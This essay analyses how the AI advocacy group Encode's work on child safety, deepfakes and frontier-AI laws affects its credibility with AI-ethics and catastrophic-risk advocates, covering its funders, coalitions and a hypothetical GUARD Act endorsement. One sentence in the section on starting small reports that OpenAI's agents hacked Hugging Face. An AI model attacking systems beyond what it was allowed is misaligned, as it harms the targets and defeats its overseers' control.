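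This gives Encode something specific to ask for. The laws it worked on in California and New York require large developers to publish such frameworks, and NVIDIA has shown that a company can cover discrimination in one. A campaign to require that everywhere would draw on Encode's knowledge of frontier AI law and on the issue it began with. Encode might also lose some of its conservative partners, many of whom dislike rules against biased software.

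Silva and Oduro think the neglect of race comes from AI safety's intellectual roots, which they, like others before them, trace to eugenics. They also quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would make every other cause irrelevant, so his reply doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on fighting surveillance. The quotation is awkward for Encode, which Tegmark's institute helps fund.

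A group can also change its agenda for reasons that have little to do with ideology or donors. In *Reconfiguring Organizational Commitments*, Gaby (2026) examines two civic groups that took up the issues of Black Lives Matter. She argues that rapid social change can push organizations into new issues without much of a plan, and that the move may permanently transform a group or end with it disbanding. ChatGPT seems to have had a similar effect on Encode, though it pulled the group away from racial justice instead of toward it. This fits Revanur's account of the change, but it may not reassure former allies who still work on bail algorithms.

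### Speaking for other people

Ethics advocates also complain that a small group of experts speaks for people it has not consulted. Some of the few advocates admitted to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 made this complaint in AI Now Institute's *Civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation to address well established harms*. They applied it to themselves too, writing that they could offer only "the perspectives of a limited few", and said that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further.

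Encode is open to this criticism too, since it once claimed to speak for a movement of young people. Revanur now prefers to let people who have suffered a harm speak for themselves.

This is a good answer for the people Encode invites, but many people harmed by AI are hard to invite because they don't know a program was involved. A mother can read her son's conversations with a chatbot, but a tenant rejected by a landlord's software may never learn why. Civil-rights organizations usually find such people through lawsuits and complaints. If Encode has few close partners among these organizations, it will hear mostly from families, artists and others who already know what happened to them.

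### Encode's funders

In 2024, according to the interview on Encode's website, its funders included groups connected to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Omidyar's philanthropy has paid for a good deal of work on the ethics side. Encode's donation page now lists seven institutional funders:

- the Heising-Simons Foundation, a California family foundation that supports science, education and human rights;
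- the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan, Duchess of Sussex;
- the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund;
- the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance, both of which work with young people;
- the Future of Life Institute;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk.

Most of these funders, by number, have no special interest in catastrophic AI risk. Coefficient Giving, whose grants attract the most criticism, isn't on the list. Encode also says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies.

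The list doesn't include amounts, so readers can learn little from it about who could influence Encode. Suppose two groups publish identical lists of seven funders, and each group raises $1.4 million. If every funder of the first group gives $200,000, losing any one of them would cost it a seventh of its budget. If one funder of the second group gives $1.1 million and the others give $50,000 each, losing the largest would cost it nearly four fifths.

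The funders may also be less separate than they look. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute. Omidyar's philanthropy helped start the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, so the old connection may have continued through that fund. Encode has some financial ties to each side, but outsiders can't tell how large they are.

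A skeptic could find gaps in Encode's policy on refusing money. It covers executives but not investors, and Tallinn invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He also signed the 2023 pause letter, however, so his investments are a poor guide to what he wants from campaigners. Encode accepts gifts from ordinary employees, and says it has received them from people at all the frontier AI companies who want their industry regulated. Some of those employees own shares worth far more than a small foundation's annual budget. Their support suggests that insiders take Encode seriously, but it could also encourage Encode to concentrate on the dangers that worry people inside AI companies, which are probably different from those that worry a public defender.

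Grant dates would help more than funders' names in judging the critics' claim that money steers priorities. If the Future of Life Institute first funded Encode before the two groups wrote to Congress together in October 2023, the claim would be more plausible. If the funding came afterward, the institute may have rewarded a group that already agreed with it. Even that would have an effect, because the group that agrees can hire staff while a similar group that still works on police surveillance cannot.

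One can also check whether Encode ever disagrees with its funders. The Future of Life Institute, one of those funders, wants to prohibit superintelligence for now. Encode signed the Declaration that contains the prohibition, but it has spent its time on disclosure and audits and has said that it wants OpenAI to succeed, so it doesn't behave like a branch of the institute. However, this test misses the campaigns that a group never starts because nobody would pay for them, which are the ones ethics advocates worry about.

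People who oppose nearly all AI regulation also criticize advocates over their funding. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Coefficient Giving (under its earlier name) of buying a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. The gap could have many other causes, including differences in trust in government and expectations about jobs. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode on a similar suspicion about who was funding it. Ethics groups have reason to be careful with arguments about funding, since a hostile official could use them just as easily against an organization funded by Ford or MacArthur.

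### What ethics and civil-liberties groups have done

Ethics groups have been more willing to cooperate than their essays suggest. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed the 2023 summit statement, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank on extreme risks where Jess Whittlestone worked. The statement mostly reflected the ethics groups' priorities. It called for enforcement of existing laws, independent testing, and rules for harms that had already happened, which the signatories described as groundwork for dealing with later risks. The think tank could therefore sign without giving up its focus on extreme risks, and the other groups did not have to discuss extinction.

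Ethics advocates seem comfortable joining catastrophic-risk groups on statements about holding companies to their duties or keeping existing laws. Margaret Mitchell signed the letter about OpenAI's restructuring, and civil-rights groups joined Encode in opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. Ethics advocates have been much less likely to sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

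Some AI ethics advocates now cite warnings of catastrophic risk to support their own arguments. In September 2026 the Senate was considering a bill that would let companies apply for waivers from financial rules, including rules on civil rights, to run AI experiments. Jina John, who works on AI policy for the ACLU (2026), argued that Congress should not endanger people's rights "at the very moment that AI leaders are warning of catastrophic risks". She did not say whether she believed the warnings, but a senator who did would have another reason to refuse the waivers.

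The AI Now Institute takes a harder line on the science. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, still distinguished real safety concerns from what the institute's website calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She points to risk assessment as an established field with rigorous methods. The institute could work with Encode on audits, which both want, but probably not on a bill justified mainly by loss of control over AI.

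Encode doesn't always lose credibility when other advocates oppose a bill it supports. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology both objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode counts among its wins. They feared that platforms with 48 hours to remove an image would delete lawful material without checking the complaint. They would have objected even if Encode had never worked on loss of control. Mozilla's opposition to SB 1047 is less clear, since Mozilla objected both to the bill's effect on open-source models and to which risks it covered.

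The largest civil-rights organizations may not need Encode very much. *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows et al., 2026) sets out an agenda for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in seven essays. The subjects include hiring software, disability, surveillance by immigration authorities, where companies put data centers, and voting. None of the titles mentions frontier models or catastrophe. In one essay, Damon Hewitt argues that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable, which is also Encode's position on preemption. The Leadership Conference can make that case to its members without help from Encode, which has ten people.

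Encode's student chapters used to have more to offer organizations like the ACLU because they also worked on police surveillance. If Encode has lost touch with these organizations, the reason may be that nobody at Encode works on police surveillance anymore, rather than distrust.

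## Credibility with catastrophic-risk advocates

People who work on catastrophic risk have less reason to doubt that Encode shares their priorities. Most of the wins it lists are part of their agenda, and two of its lawyers came from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. They are more likely to worry that, by working with parents, musicians and family-policy conservatives, Encode might end up supporting bills that do nothing about loss of control, or get used to telling those partners what they like to hear.

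### Clauses that partners can trade away

Anton Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (2025) is the fullest statement of the worry that joint work dilutes the catastrophic-risk agenda. Leicht, a policy writer who wants federal rules for frontier models, thinks the child-safety groups and unions that fought the moratorium have little reason to help pass such rules. A union worried about layoffs, for example, can ask for a bill that covers only layoffs.

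A bill might combine rules on children's chatbots with tests of frontier models. Lobbyists would struggle to defeat a children's bill, but they could offer to stop fighting it if the testing clause were removed. Few voters would notice the removal. Leicht doubts that child-safety groups would risk their own bill to keep the clause. He also fears that they would decide catastrophic-risk groups attract hostile lobbyists, and stop inviting them to coordination calls.

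The White House framework of March 2026 partly supports Leicht. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* points out that the framework covered child safety and data centers but left out biological risks and loss of control. It also left out algorithmic bias, so civil-rights groups had the same complaint. But California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws as separate bills, which gave partners with other concerns little to trade. Leicht also expected the super PAC Leading the Future to scare members of Congress away from groups that had opposed the moratorium. Revanur thinks its attacks have instead brought some candidates more name recognition and donations.

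Leicht wanted catastrophic-risk groups to negotiate quietly with the industry's side before the midterms, accepting preemption of some state laws in return for narrow but strong federal rules. He admitted that this would cost them allies. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 came close to that bargain. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times, whereas Illinois will require one a year from 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it anyway. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years could reasonably ask whether the two groups gave up too much for their partners. But loyalty wasn't their only reason. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

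Separate groups that work together can limit the dilution of their messages by keeping their names apart. In early 2026, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK was planning a joint protest with Pull the Plug, which works mainly on present harms. He kept a separate sign-up page and separate demands to keep his group's message on future AI. In his experience, most people in AI safety like broad protests in theory but have misgivings once they meet the partners. An organization that works on both issues can't use his solution, because it has one name and one staff.

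Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a broad coalition would push Encode toward the lowest common denominator. Revanur called this a fair concern. She said Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will support. She also pointed to the trust Encode has built with its partners over three preemption fights.

The limits help Encode avoid supporting a bad bill, but they can't ensure that a good clause stays in someone else's bill. Trust among these partners might, but they built it while each was defending its own laws. The preemption fights never required any of them to risk its own bill to save an audit requirement.

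### Allies with bad bills

Some of the ideas that partners bring may do harm even if they don't set back the catastrophic-risk agenda. Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* (2025) that age limits have failed on every kind of website that has tried them. Children lie about their age or move to less careful sites, and downloads of software that hides a user's location soared when Britain's Online Safety Act took effect. A check strict enough to work would invade everyone's privacy, while a weak one would let AI companies blame parents when something goes wrong.

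Campaigns against data centers raise a similar problem. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, warns that Bernie Sanders's proposal could associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI and corrects false claims about AI's water use, doubts that such bans would slow the technology. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours.

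The fight against preemption protects bad state laws along with good ones. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, defends state laws on frontier models but calls the average AI bill "horrible" and technologically illiterate. Encode has therefore spent much of its time defending states' power to pass bills that some people on its own side oppose.

Others in the field think allies don't need to reason well to be useful. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case for working with opponents of data centers. Some child-safety proposals would also help directly with frontier risks. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* (2025), Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers test before parents buy them. His group had lobbied for a California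 bill that originally required safety audits of AI products for children. An auditor who learns to look for manipulation in a children's chatbot could use some of the same skills on a frontier model. But legislators weakened the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Encode's main protection against bad bills is Nathan Calvin, who checks how each child-safety bill a partner proposes would affect free speech. Revanur said that Encode values free speech and children's safety equally. Encode therefore has to judge each bill individually, which is looser than following a fixed rule such as "no bill that makes adults show identification to use a chatbot".

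Outsiders also can't check limits that a group keeps private. They can see which bills Encode endorses but not which ones it turns down, and if it stays silent on a bill, its staff may have objected or may have been busy. Encode backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act although EFF feared that platforms would delete lawful material, so Encode's limit must allow at least that much risk to speech. Publishing a list of rejected bills would embarrass partners, but Encode could publish its criteria without naming anyone.

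### Whether small laws use up the demand

Masley also worries that once a politician gets credit for being tough on AI through a symbolic measure, such as banning data centers, voters may see no need for a later bill regulating frontier models. This reverses the distraction argument, since popular causes would be taking attention from catastrophic risk. Leicht similarly expects companies to support narrow child-safety rules because those rules end the political pressure.

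State legislatures have not behaved this way so far. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Illinois already had laws on hiring software and deepfakes when it passed the strictest frontier law in the country. Masley says he is not very confident in his argument. He may still be right about Congress, which passes far fewer laws.

Child-safety groups have the same fear about child-safety laws. In March 2026, EPIC and a coalition that included many of these groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a California ballot measure (EPIC, 2026). They said it would limit families' right to sue and lock in protections that were too narrow. Encode would find it hard to persuade such partners that a weak law is always better than none.

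Qureshi asked Revanur whether SB 53 might lower expectations elsewhere. Revanur pointed to the audits in Illinois and argued that if California had passed nothing, Congress would have offered something worse, perhaps an entirely voluntary framework. The negotiations over preemption support both Qureshi's concern and Revanur's reply. When the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a federal deal in 2025, he offered little more on safety than SB 53 as national law, and Leicht replied that this was too little to win over catastrophic-risk groups. SB 53 had become the industry side's opening offer, but it didn't limit later offers, which included audits by June 2026.

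Revanur also defended Encode's habit of starting small. Encode looks for something that a couple of companies already do voluntarily and tries to make it a legal duty for every company. Those companies then find the bill hard to attack, and it binds the ones that do less. But this approach lets companies choose the starting point, because Encode has no practice to write into law if no company does anything about a danger. No company voluntarily accepts liability for a catastrophe or a limit on what it may build.

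She acknowledged that higher risks might require "more aggressive things" within a year or two, and said Encode would be ready. She noted that many advocates expect a shock, such as a disruptive cyberattack, to create the political will. Two months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If Encode has since moved from asking only for disclosure and audits to lobbying for liability or limits on release, she was right about its readiness; otherwise, its critics have a better case.

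### The advocate and the inquirer

Masley objects most strongly to advocates winning people over with claims they know are false. Many people believe that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water, and a safety group could recruit some of them by agreeing. He thinks this would attract people who don't check facts, and would make it harder to get others to consider the field's much stranger claims about superhuman AI. He says he knows of no AI safety group that does this.

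Revanur described the same pressure from the advocate's side. People succeed in politics by knowing what moves each audience, she said, and an advocate can become "the master of some message" without asking whether she believes it. AI safety circles reward careful and unsparing analysis, which isn't enough to pass laws. She calls these the habits of the soldier and the scout, and thinks getting good at one tends to erode the other. So she occasionally tries to ask herself what she has got wrong, and she tries to spend time with smart people who will disagree with her.

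Her main example is her own change of mind about catastrophic risk, which she credits to one of these moments of stepping back. Earlier in the interview, though, she credited her daily use of language models. The scout's habit may have helped her accept evidence that had become hard to miss, but it didn't help her see the danger early.

Encode's conciliatory statement about OpenAI is a harder case, because Revanur defended it on strategic grounds, saying that Encode would need to work with the company later. Qureshi didn't ask Revanur whether she also believed the statement, and she may, but readers can't tell which of Encode's sentences were written for diplomatic reasons.

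Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks advocates can simply say what they fear. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that people had advised his group to focus on "current issues". Instead, it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk and superintelligence. This shows that politicians will listen to someone who talks about extinction, but it is weak evidence about legislation, because a lawmaker gives up less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law that a rich industry opposes.

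In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor complains that groups focused on harms short of extinction have taken over the term "AI safety". Eryk Salvaggio, from the opposite side, thinks the term hides questions about corporate power. Encode uses it with both audiences, and each has some reason to wonder what Encode means by it.

### A request to endorse the GUARD Act

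These worries could arise together in a single decision, as with the GUARD Act, a bill introduced by Senator Josh Hawley. According to R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, the bill would require everyone to verify their age before using a chatbot that generates new content, and would bar anyone under 18 from using a companion chatbot. Penalties would reach $100,000 per violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved the bill, according to The Blaze's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech*.

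EFF argues that the age checks could apply to almost every public chatbot, including customer-service bots, and would make companies collect sensitive identity data. Supporters see an emergency, and the head of the American Association for Justice said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) that predatory chatbots were targeting more and more children.

Suppose a family-policy group that has helped to fight preemption asks a small spanning organization to endorse the bill. (The request is invented, and the answers below don't describe Encode's position on the GUARD Act.)

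| Answer | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | The partner's gratitude, and a stronger claim on its help in the next fight | Trust among free-speech and privacy groups, and among safety advocates who think age checks fail |
| Refuse | A public record of keeping to its limits | Some of the partner's goodwill |
| Say nothing | No public quarrel and no staff time | The partner notices the missing signature, and nobody learns whether the group has limits |

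Endorsing age checks could later make it awkward for a group to tell its partner to reject them as part of a deal. In June 2026, the White House was offering Congress age verification and two online safety bills in return for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Senator Blackburn's office said the package would not block every state law on AI or child safety, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. If the GUARD Act passed separately, the partner would have less to gain from the White House's offer, but also less to lose if Congress blocked state laws on chatbots.

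Refusing would put the group on the same side as NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association that called the bill an "identity verification and surveillance regime". The group's reasons might be closer to EFF's, but a mother whose child died after using a chatbot may see only that it agrees with the industry. The trust Revanur describes would help, because someone from the group could phone the partner and explain before the refusal became public.

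How much a refusal hurts the group also depends on what it needs next. Starting in January, Senate Democrats can block preemption without conservative help if they stay united. But overriding a veto of a strong federal law would take Republican votes, and the family-policy group may know how to get them.

A small staff may be tempted to stay silent, and doing so once might do little damage. If it became a habit, partners could stay silent when the group asked them to defend audits. The group would probably do better to offer its support if the sponsors replaced universal age checks with safety tests before release, much as Weiss proposed. Many partners would reject that offer, since Weiss himself calls age checks the "linchpin" of most rules for children. The group should then refuse to endorse the bill and publish its reasons, because endorsing, as a favor, a bill it thinks harms free speech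 would confirm what critics on both sides suspect.

### Signs that the cost is small

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht warns that a popular movement would turn into an "everything bagel" of populist causes and make real public support look fake. But he calls Encode a great example of an effective organization because it had combined its youth brand with support for laws against sexual images of children. He recommends groups that speak for one constituency and don't look primarily concerned with AI safety. Encode has since moved away from that model. It no longer claims to speak for young people, and it is best known for its work on laws on frontier AI.

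Other coverage is also favorable. Qureshi asked Revanur difficult questions, but her summary on the Effective Altruism Forum presents unlikely coalitions as Encode's strategic advantage. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support Encode, so its work on deepfakes and children hasn't driven away two important catastrophic-risk funders. Without knowing the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether Encode would receive more if it dropped that work.

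Some people in the field think a broad base is essential. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy argues that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. For advocates who agree with him, Encode's partners are a reason to trust it more. McCoy was then running the left-wing side of Humans First. The group soon became conservative, which shows how quickly such an alliance can change.

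The clearest penalty in that article was for inflammatory language, not for working on both agendas. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Encode has been careful to stay polite, even to OpenAI, so it runs little risk of losing allies over its language.

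Working on both issues has therefore probably hurt Encode's credibility less with catastrophic-risk advocates than with AI ethics advocates. Catastrophic-risk groups share staff, funders and most of their legislative goals with Encode, whose shift away from police surveillance left it with less to offer civil-rights organizations. But the evidence about both groups is thin. Leicht wrote three of the main texts behind the catastrophic-risk advocates' worries, and most of the others are blog or forum posts about data centers or public protest. Nobody has published a survey of funders or a list of rejected grant applications, and people who quietly decide not to work with Encode have no reason to post about it.
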